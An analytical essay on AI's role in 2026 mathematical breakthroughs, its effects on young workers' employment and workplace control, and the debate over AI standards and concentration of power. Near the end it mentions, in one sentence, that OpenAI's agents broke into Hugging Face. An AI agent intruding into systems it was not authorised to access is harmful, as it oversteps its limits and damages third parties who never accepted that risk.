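Mathematics is Altman's strongest evidence that AI can aid discovery. At DevDay, Patwardhan said OpenAI's models had helped solve more than 100 problems that had been open for decades. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, which mathematicians now call "The Drop".

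The result Altman cited at the UN concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether the equations can "blow up", with some quantity such as speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) showed that the equations can blow up. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, spinning faster as its core shrinks.

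The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September, after rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher at the company. OpenAI started with about 100 copies of the agent and increased the number to as many as 10,000. The copies exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours and used millions of dollars' worth of computing.

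In the terms economists use, this was automation. People chose the problems and paid for the computers, and the machines did the mathematics.

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on closely related problems with the help of OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had begun its effort only after hearing about theirs. He asked whether the company had trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained their drafts, and said he got no answer. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before it was public, but said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It also acknowledged that the pair had been first with their work on the Euler equations, a related problem.

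On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than the one OpenAI had made public ten weeks earlier. People working with AI could still improve on what the machines had done, but Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent months on work that OpenAI, with enough computers, finished in four days.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics since 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which no smaller whole number except 1 divides. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many primes lie below a number x. The hypothesis limits how wrong the estimate can be. For any x above about 2,700, the error is less than

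√x × ln x ÷ 8π

where ln is the natural logarithm. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the estimate can't miss by more than about 1.1 million.

Alpöge had a larger part in this proof than people had in OpenAI's. He had been interested in the problem since he was a student. In his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier setting and then steered the search towards one where he might be able to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

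This is closer to what Altman means by a Renaissance, because an expert used a tool to achieve something he had wanted for most of his career, though he said he was no longer keeping up by the time they achieved it.

Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It was 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean people had ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed it with several different checking programs. But Alpöge published no paper explaining the argument in ordinary language. He first said this would have taken more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and put the figure at about 60,000. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as guessing that "most is unnecessary in the end".

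He seems to have been right. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician who ran his own checks, also confirmed a version from 25 November that had only 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. A few people could read that in a year or two. Much of the difficulty therefore came from haste and a private joke, and it would be wrong to conclude that AI proofs must be unreadable.

Alessandro Maria Masullo worked for more than a decade on a rival proof, which is about 900 pages long and was written without AI. He showed it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, and they are still working through it. If it holds up, people were about to prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI, in a form that other people could read.

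### Whether anybody needs to understand the proof

A proof can add to knowledge even if nobody reads it. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers on what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and those consequences are now theorems. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, which was certain to be right only if a generalised form of the hypothesis held. Alpöge's proof covers that form too, so people can now rely on the test completely without knowing why the hypothesis is true.

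But mathematicians usually want to know why a result is true. Almost all of them already believed the Riemann hypothesis. Terence Tao of UCLA said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between areas that had seemed separate. Those ideas could then help with other problems. Alpöge's proof may well contain such ideas, but until people find them, nobody can teach them to a student or use them elsewhere, just as nobody could teach or use Lucretius's poem before Poggio found it.

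William Thurston, a leading 20th-century geometer, made a similar point in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. Many mathematicians were unhappy when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer in 1976 to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought that few of them doubted the result and that they wanted to understand it. He believed mathematicians succeed by improving how people understand mathematics, more than by adding to a list of true statements.

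Mathematicians have also accepted human proofs that very few people have ever fully understood. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra, in more than 10,000 pages of journal articles. Still, when each part was written, somebody understood it and could answer questions about it, whereas Claude sometimes filled that role for Alpöge's proof.

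The Clay Institute has sided with Thurston so far. It called the Riemann proof historic, but a computer's check is not enough for the prize, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Mathematicians must also understand the proof, and it must gain broad acceptance.

Alpöge saw both sides of the argument. In a statement quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026), he called the proof "a loss of a principal guiding light", but what he had seen along the way convinced him that it was also "one dawn across science of something far greater". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that other mathematicians have warned publicly that AI could damage their field. Landymore reports that many are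 furious with AI companies for taking the credit for results and leaving other people to check and make sense of them. Their complaint is reasonable, because working out what a machine's proof means takes months and earns little fame, even though it is now the part of the job that adds most to human understanding.

Researchers also have a new temptation to skip that part. STOC is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, a field close to mathematics. Its programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The two previous conferences each attracted about 800 submissions. The 2027 conference has 1,665, even though the committee limited each author to five. Some of the increase must be real progress, since AI has solved many problems in the field this year.

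The committee did not ban AI, and its reviewers may use it too. It made the submissions public under their authors' names and asked for a video with each one in which an author explains the work. An author can also use AI to write the video's script, but still has to read it aloud.

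## What AI is doing to jobs, pay and control at work

An employer doesn't have to hire a junior worker if an AI agent can do the routine part of the job. Economists have been looking for signs that American employers are hiring fewer junior workers. They have found no general loss of jobs, but fewer people in their early twenties now work in the occupations where AI is most useful.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

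*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the US payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, based mostly on ratings by GPT-4. Bookkeeping clerks and receptionists, for example, are fairly exposed, and construction workers are not.

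Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs employed 19% fewer young people than they would have if they had grown as fast as the others. The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

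Employers hired fewer of these young people, but few of them lost a job. Since 2022, young people in the occupations most exposed to AI have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large as in the least exposed occupations. Unlike Britain's handloom weavers, who saw their own trade collapse, a graduate who isn't hired may never know that the job once existed.

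Pay has hardly changed. Starting salaries for young workers show no clear relationship with how exposed their jobs are to AI. Autor and Thompson's research suggests that pay should rise where machines take over simple tasks and fall where they take over expert ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these two effects may be cancelling each other out, or that pay is slow to adjust. Their data also leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs exposed to AI.

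A gap in employment could come from differences between employers rather than from AI. Young programmers might, for instance, be concentrated in firms that were struggling anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also check, for one age group at a time, whether a firm's more exposed jobs shrank more than its less exposed jobs in the same month. This method finds no gap if a bank cuts its young staff by a tenth in every job, but a large one if it cuts young analysts by a fifth and keeps all its young security guards. Repeating the comparison for older staff shows whether the bank cut analysts of all ages or only young ones.

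In this test, young workers' employment in exposed jobs still tends to fall, but the precision of the estimate varies with the choice of firms. The test finds no measurable effect for older workers. Earlier versions of the study led with within-firm estimates of 13% and then 16%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now lead with the 19% figure because it requires no modelling choices. That makes it easier to understand, but it also rules out fewer other explanations, so the rise from 13% to 19% doesn't mean the evidence against AI has strengthened by that much.

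Education is the biggest complication. Allowing for the share of college graduates in each occupation shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from about 18 percentage points to 9. If the pandemic left graduates less prepared for work, the lower figure is closer to AI's effect. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case allowing for education hides some of AI's effect. The pattern also appears in occupations with few graduates, where the most exposed jobs shrank and the least exposed grew.

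The exposed occupations had also boomed early in the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT. By November 2022 they had returned to roughly their old position relative to other jobs, but they kept falling for more than three years, which a return to normal can't explain. Rising interest rates are another possible cause, but *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) argues that they don't account for the especially large drop in entry-level hiring. Adjusting for interest rates leaves the 18 points almost unchanged.

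National surveys show a much weaker pattern, which is a bigger concern for the study. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. ADP's sample contains few very small firms, which may have been hiring young people whom larger firms turned away.

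### The firms that adopted AI in Denmark

Brynjolfsson and colleagues know which jobs AI could affect, but not which firms in their sample use it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) have that information for Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to official records, then compared the pay and hours of workers who had taken up chatbots with those of similar workers who had not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

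Researchers found that using chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains in productivity.

The American and Danish studies therefore have roughly similar findings on pay, but they differ on why young workers are doing badly. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but firms that encouraged chatbots did not cut it more than other firms. If AI were taking over young people's tasks, we would expect the cuts to appear first where people were using it.

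Several explanations are possible. The Danish data end in December 2024, before agents could finish a day's work unaided. The comparison may also be weakened because about 40% of workers had used chatbots even where their employer did not promote them. Some firms may have stopped hiring before they adopted AI because they expected it to improve. Others may have cut staff after losing business to rivals that used AI. Even so, Humlum and Vestergaard provide the best evidence that chatbots did not cause the first two years of the decline, though it doesn't cover what agents have done since.

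Danish workers' tasks did change. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. This is a small-scale example of the task model's reinstatement effect. Chatbot users were also somewhat more likely to change occupation. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but too few switched to raise the average. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, RFBerlin's summary of the research, Humlum warns that looking only at headline employment and wages will miss the change already under way.

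American evidence from 2026 also suggests that employers are cutting back on hiring more than they are firing people. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers highly exposed to AI, though it saw signs that hiring of younger ones had slowed. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026), two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because their position was eliminated. About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned.

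These companies are customers of an AI vendor, so they probably use AI more than most. A manager may also prefer to attribute a hiring freeze to AI when it has other causes. Still, the companies describe the same pattern that appears in the payroll records.

### What Anthropic's labels measure

Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, a regular analysis of what people do with Claude. Software classifies a large sample of conversations into five types. Anthropic counts two of these as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document. In a feedback loop, Claude does the work and the user sends back short corrections, such as asking for a more casual email. Anthropic counts the other three types as augmentation: learning, validation (Claude checks the user's work) and task iteration (the user and Claude develop a piece of work together).

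PPC Land reports that augmentation made up 53% of conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer version, in February 2026, up from 52% three months earlier. Companies that build Claude into their own software mostly use it for automation, and Anthropic classified 77% of that use as automation in September 2025. In its March 2026 report on the Index, Anthropic (2026) found that this share had since dropped sharply. The drop may not mean that businesses are automating less, because coding work had been moving into this data, and a coding agent splits one job into many small requests, which Anthropic labels separately.

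How much of a task people hand over to AI also depends on the product they use. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) compared how people produce a blog post or article. They typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times in a chat, but wrote a single prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent. Since more and more people use agents, automation could grow rapidly overall even if the share of augmentation in chats stays steady.

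Neither label shows whether anybody lost a job. In February, 42% of conversations on Claude.ai were personal and another 12% were coursework. Someone who uses Claude to translate a letter from her grandmother has automated the translation, but she probably wouldn't have hired a translator otherwise.

AI use that counts as augmentation can still reduce hiring. Neely describes a company that decided it didn't need junior analysts because its executives could use AI to query its databases themselves. An executive who refines a query with Claude would count as augmented, but the data wouldn't include the analyst the company never hired.

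The labels are more informative about whole occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations where people used Claude more for automation, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew more slowly, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in automation. Augmentation had no clear relationship with employment among young people and a slightly positive one among people over 40. This is some of the best evidence that AI has contributed to the decline, because few other explanations would predict that the decline depends on how people use Claude. It is still a correlation, and it doesn't help interpret any single conversation.

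### National productivity and the labour share

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. In the same quarter, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. Neither figure isolates AI's effect, so they don't establish that AI is making the economy somewhat more productive while its owners take the gains.

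Output per hour also changes when firms buy other machinery, when people work harder, or when business shifts from restaurants to oil wells. AI could have a large effect on some tasks and still be hard to see. If it raised output by a fifth in tasks that account for a twentieth of the economy, total output would rise by only about 1%. The effect can also take years to appear, because firms first spend time on training and reorganisation. Humlum and Vestergaard compare their findings to the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

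When workers receive about half of all income, a fall of one percentage point in the labour share costs them about 2% of their pay, enough to cancel a year of productivity growth at the current rate. AI could lower the share by taking over tasks, as in the ten-task economy. But the share has been drifting down since about 1970, and economists have also blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies.

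The way the labour share is calculated also makes it hard to interpret. Gross domestic income includes the wear on equipment, and the computers in data centres lose their value within a few years, so building more of them can lower the labour share even if nobody's pay falls. Higher tariffs can lower it too, because they also count towards gross domestic income. A self-employed driver's earnings count as income but not as employee pay. Historians still disagree about what happened to the labour share during Engels' pause, nearly two centuries ago, so figures for a single quarter of 2026 can't show how AI has affected it.

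### Who sets the pace

None of these figures measures whether people feel like cogs. In a cotton mill, the engine set the pace and the overseer checked that people kept up. Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers, can do both.

Software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers is already common. For a 2025 OECD study, Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. About 90% of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. Most of the managers thought the tools improved their decisions, though some worried about unclear responsibility and workers' health. The researchers didn't survey workers, and many of the tools didn't use AI.

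Amazon's warehouses, where scanners record how fast people work, are the best-known example. In 2023 Gutelius and Pinto of the University of Illinois Chicago surveyed 1,484 of the company's American warehouse workers. Of these, 41% said they had been injured on the job, and 69% said they had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. Amazon disputed the findings, and injured workers may have been more likely to respond. Lifting boxes is hard on the body at any speed, so the survey can't separate the software's effects from those of the work itself.

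Software can also control people while leaving them much freedom. Wood, Graham and colleagues studied online freelancers in South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa in 2019. Platforms ranked them by customers' ratings but did not tell them how to do each job. Many had varied, complex work and chose when to do it. But they also worked irregular hours, lost sleep and felt isolated, because a bad rating could lose them their next customer. These freelancers resemble the handloom weavers, who controlled their own day but worked longer and longer hours.

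Governments can limit what employers do with the same machines, as the Factory Acts did. A 2021 California law bans warehouse quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or using the toilet. A European Union directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a platform worker, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

AI has also created jobs similar to the pin-making Adam Smith described, such as labelling examples for models to learn from. In January 2023, TIME reported that Kenyan workers employed by a contractor called Sama took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, which OpenAI used to build a safety filter. The workers said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. All four workers TIME interviewed said the work had scarred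 them mentally. They helped to make the product that Altman says should free people from being cogs. AI companies now also pay doctors and lawyers far more to grade difficult answers.

### Supervising an army of agents

Well-paid staff increasingly check what AI produces. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues studied Anthropic's workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026). By August, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Staff produced more code, sales and contracts per person, but even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

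Managing the agents has become a job in itself. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it took up 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude, up from 10% before. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, would expect this. His *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) points to a field of safety research from the 1980s whose central idea is that automation changes the kind of work people do rather than simply reducing the amount.

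The mill hands had to keep up with their engine, whereas Anthropic's agents spend 80% of session time waiting for a person. A waiting agent does no harm by itself, and Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The pressure on employees comes from the company and its culture. One employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. Wilmers and colleagues also found that the company discourages work in private messages, which agents can't see.

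Anthropic found that employees can feel watched when their leaders push AI on them, as Cawley (2026) reports in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*.

Some workers do gain discretion. In a 2025 study of 5,172 customer-support agents, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that giving agents AI-suggested replies, which they could edit or ignore, raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%. Beginners improved most, and customers asked for a manager less often. In Denmark, chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use reported more creativity and job satisfaction, though those employers may be better to work for in other ways.

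Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users in spring 2026. Those who handed over the most work were the most optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, their autonomy and the meaning of their work. But they chose to use Claude and often decided what to give it, whereas warehouse workers don't choose their scanners. About 30% of the respondents had computing or mathematical jobs and only 12% were women, so the survey provides little evidence about people who have AI imposed on them.

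These cases suggest that the same technology gives more freedom to people who can direct or refuse it. Anthropic's hiring managers, for example, increasingly look for autonomy and judgement, so the people they hire probably have more say over their work than most. These hires also have skills that other employers want, whereas the Kenyan labellers had neither advantage.

### Altman's advice to young workers

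According to Hałas's column in iMagazine, a young person at DevDay asked Altman about the job market, and he answered that this is the best moment in history to start a career, as long as you are very ambitious, because whole categories of jobs will disappear. The column paraphrases him and is openly hostile, so his own words may have been gentler.

In August 2025, Altman told the video journalist Cleo Abram that if he were 22 and graduating, he would feel like "the luckiest kid in all of history". He was more worried about 62-year-olds who didn't want to retrain. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said it would in many ways be very hard to "outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI. But he thought people would keep finding ways to be useful to each other, because they care much more about other people than about machines, according to Digital Watch's transcript.

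So far, Altman has been wrong about who should worry. In the payroll data, the shortfall in jobs exposed to AI is among 22-year-olds. Among people over 50, employment has changed about as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Many AI users share Altman's general expectation but not his optimism about the young. Over a third of those in Anthropic's survey thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job within a year. The payroll records suggest that juniors who already have a job are safer than that, and that getting a job is harder than keeping one.

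Juniors fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% by 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The number of junior openings has also fallen sharply since December. The smaller share alone wouldn't show this, because a fast-growing company can hire a smaller share of juniors without hiring fewer of them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) cites researchers who told the Guardian they doubted Anthropic's motives and the framing of its report, which says its agents do the work of junior engineers. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and the report also advertises those agents.

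Altman's advice is hard to test because it depends on ambition, which payroll records don't measure. Some evidence supports the advice. Young people who do get into jobs exposed to AI start on about the same pay as before, and the Danes who used chatbots and changed occupation did well. Americans are also applying to start many more businesses than before the pandemic. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI employ more senior people than other start-ups do.

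Ambition also doesn't replace experience. The company that stopped hiring junior analysts saved their salaries, but Neely points out that juniors learn what to question in the results by writing and defending database queries. An ambitious graduate can practise at home with Claude, and the experiments on learning suggest this works if she asks it for explanations, but she will find it harder to practise defending her conclusions to a sceptical boss.

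Altman also predicts that whole categories of jobs will disappear, which hasn't happened yet. Total employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026. For a young person who isn't unusually ambitious, less exposed occupations have been the better choice, since the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in them grew by 10%. But the gains in those occupations haven't made up for the losses in more exposed ones. Overall employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at the firms in the sample is about 2% lower than in November 2022, while employment in every older age group has grown.

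## Who would hold power in an AI Renaissance

A company's own managers decide whether to give its junior analysts' work to an AI agent. The companies that build AI make larger decisions, such as which models to train, who may use them and at what price. Altman says power over AI should be widely spread, but Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, thinks Altman's plan would concentrate it.

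### Koopman's case for industry

Koopman argues that Renaissance patrons held power and used it to enrich their own palaces and churches. Ordinary people's lives barely improved, and an English builder's daily wage bought less food in 1600 than in 1475.

Altman credits the Industrial Revolution with the greatest improvement in living conditions in history. Around 1800, one English child in three died before the age of five, compared with about one in 200 today. He attributes the improvement to power moving to the masses through democracy, individual rights and the freedom to innovate. Leonardo drew a flying machine at a prince's court, and two bicycle mechanics from Dayton, Ohio, built one 400 years later.

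Koopman concludes that the international standards Altman wants would bring patronage back. They would cement the power of existing companies, including OpenAI, and let officials decide "what gets made and who gets to see it". He would rather have everyday people use AI to improve their own lives.

Altman says he wants that too, and in April he sounded like Koopman. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that what people can do with AI will dwarf what they could do with steam engines or electricity. He also wrote that either a few companies will hold power in the future or people will hold it in a decentralised way, and that the second is much better. So the two men mostly disagree about history and whether standards would help.

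Koopman is right about wages, and painters did work to their patrons' orders. But he leaves out printing, which spread knowledge because many printers competed for customers. He also quotes Thomas Hobbes's line about life being "poor, nasty, brutish and short", which is an odd choice for an argument against regulation because Hobbes was describing life without a government.

Koopman's main artistic example doesn't fit well either. He says only a relative handful of people had seen Michelangelo's *David* before the Industrial Revolution, but the statue stood in Florence's main square from 1504 to 1873, where anyone in the city could see it for free. He is pleased that a full-size cast went on show in London in 1857, in a museum that soon lit its galleries with gas so that working people could visit after their shifts. Industry supplied the gas, but the cast was a gift from the Grand Duke of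 Tuscany to Queen Victoria, who gave it to the museum, and a government department ran the museum.

### Whether machines spread power by themselves

Koopman's figures for child deaths are about right, but they span more than two centuries. Much of the fall came after 1900, partly because of clean water, vaccines and other public measures.

Machines also took power away from people. Britain's mills bought most of their cotton from the American South, where enslaved people grew it. The enslaved population of the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860, largely because the mills made cotton so profitable. In Britain, Parliament banned trade unions from 1799 to 1824.

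Koopman could reply that he credits democracy and individual rights as well as machines. But then he should also credit some of the laws that came with them, such as the limits on child labour. Politics did a lot to decide who got the gains from industry, though no law could have made English labourers as rich as they are today without the machines.

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who were bicycle mechanics, are a better example of everyday innovators. They paid for their experiments with the profits from their shop. They flew in 1903, days after Samuel Langley, who had $50,000 from the US War Department, crashed his aircraft into the Potomac River. But even everyday innovators can try to shut out the next ones. The Wrights then spent years suing rival aircraft builders over their patents. In 1917 the government, which needed aircraft for the war, pushed the industry into sharing its patents.

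A small business cannot afford to build a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. People can do a great deal with a model someone else has built, but they then depend on its supplier.

### What Altman proposed

At the Security Council, Altman named the dangers of losing control of AI and of concentrating power. He had been blunter about concentration of power eight days earlier, at a conference run by the software company Salesforce. Constantin (2026), in *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*, quotes him as saying that some AI companies could get too much power and "push a worldview out on people".

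His remedy has several parts, according to Stanciuc and 凤凰网:

- **Common tests.** Countries would measure what models can do and how risky they are in the same way, so that they could compare evidence and check that developers comply.
- **Incident reporting.** Developers would report failures quickly, using shared categories, so that others could learn from them before a disaster.
- **Secure channels.** Governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure would share newly discovered weaknesses and threats.
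- **Human oversight.** People would keep meaningful oversight of AI systems as these became more autonomous.

Each government would decide how to put the standards into its own law. Altman said the standards should not entrench existing companies, and should support newcomers as well as established labs. He said they should also support both open developers, who let anyone download their models, and closed ones, who don't.

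Altman wants the United States to lead much of the work on AI standards. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, dated 21 September, has a section headed "The United States should lead". *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* (Curi, 2026) reports that a centre in the US Commerce Department would coordinate the standards, with help from AI safety institutes around the world.

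An earlier version gives Koopman's objection more support. In July, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports. This resembles patronage, since somebody would decide who had behaved well enough to get access. Similarly, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries that give up the bomb and accept inspections can get help with nuclear power. The treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but it also recognised a special status for the five countries that already had the bomb.

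The US government has shown little interest in leading such an effort. The day before Altman spoke, Donald Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, ABC News reported. But the weekend before, according to Curi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed having their governments notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Such an agreement would provide part of the incident reporting Altman proposed, but it would give other countries no say.

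### Whether standards protect large companies

Safety rules can protect large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If testing, audits and reports cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, and one with $50 million would spend 40%.

Something like this happened after Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites soon used about 15% fewer outside suppliers for things like advertising and measuring traffic, and that the market for these suppliers became about 17% more concentrated. Google gained the most relative to its competitors.

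But the privacy law applied to small companies as well as large ones. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, presents the company's proposal that Congress pass mandatory safety rules only for the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems. A start-up would pay nothing until it got close to the frontier, and by then $20 million would be small compared with its computing bill. If Congress limited the rules to those laboratories and kept that limit in place, most of the cost problem would disappear.

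Lehane also argues that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because the leading labs now largely set their own rules. Koopman doesn't address this. He compares a world where officials and big companies decide with one where everyday people do, but without any standards the big companies would still decide how to build and test their own models.

Large companies could still gain in less obvious ways. OpenAI would probably help design the tests, and might favour ones that suit its own methods. A company with access to a secure channel would learn of a new weakness before rivals without access.

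Open developers face a harder problem with monitoring. They publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with a suitable computer can run it. Lehane says safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". But he also wants the law to make developers monitor their models for misbehaviour, and a developer can't monitor a model that a stranger has downloaded.

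This matters little while open-weight models stay below the frontier. Lehane writes that most of them compete on cost, control and speed. But he expects them to increasingly approach today's frontier, and a monitoring rule would then favour companies that keep their models on their own servers. Regulators could write a separate test for open models, or raise the threshold as defences improved. If they did neither, Koopman would be at least partly right, whatever Altman intended.

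### The White House accord and the "bad things"

On 29 September, the day Altman spoke at DevDay, Trump published an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord commits them to certain safety practices but is voluntary.

Altman called the Trump AI accord "much better than nothing" but said that in some sense it "has no real power" (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*). He thought it would carry some social force, because people could point to it when a company broke its word, but he said that more would be needed over time.

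Many smaller companies were happy to have no law. Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry* (2026) reported that founders and investors in San Francisco were delighted with the White House's position. Start-ups have good reason to watch for rules that would shut them out, so their reaction lends Koopman some support. But most companies would rather not be regulated, including those that regulation would barely affect.

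An agreement among large companies can also entrench them, even if no government officials are involved. Altman told Vanity Fair that AI companies would need exemptions from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, before they could discuss slowing down together. Chatbot subscribers had already sued OpenAI, Anthropic and two other companies in September, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. If the leading companies agree privately on how fast to develop AI, the public has even less control over them than it would over a regulator.

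In his best-known remark from those weeks, Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI and for people "having the agency", according to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He was answering a question from Politico about how OpenAI's view of new rules differed from Anthropic's. He meant things like scams and hacks, which he thought nobody could prevent entirely without severely restricting access to AI, and he still ruled out accepting catastrophic risks.

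This is close to Koopman's position, and it is partly reasonable. Societies accept car accidents and bank fraud for similar reasons. But Altman spoke of accepting "risks that we understand", and OpenAI hadn't understood the risk when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take that risk either, and the people who benefit from a new model are often not the ones who get hacked.

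Amodei goes further than Altman on regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei has proposed a regulator, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, that could require tests and audits and block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. This regulator would have more power over OpenAI than anything in the accord, and more of the official discretion that Koopman fears.

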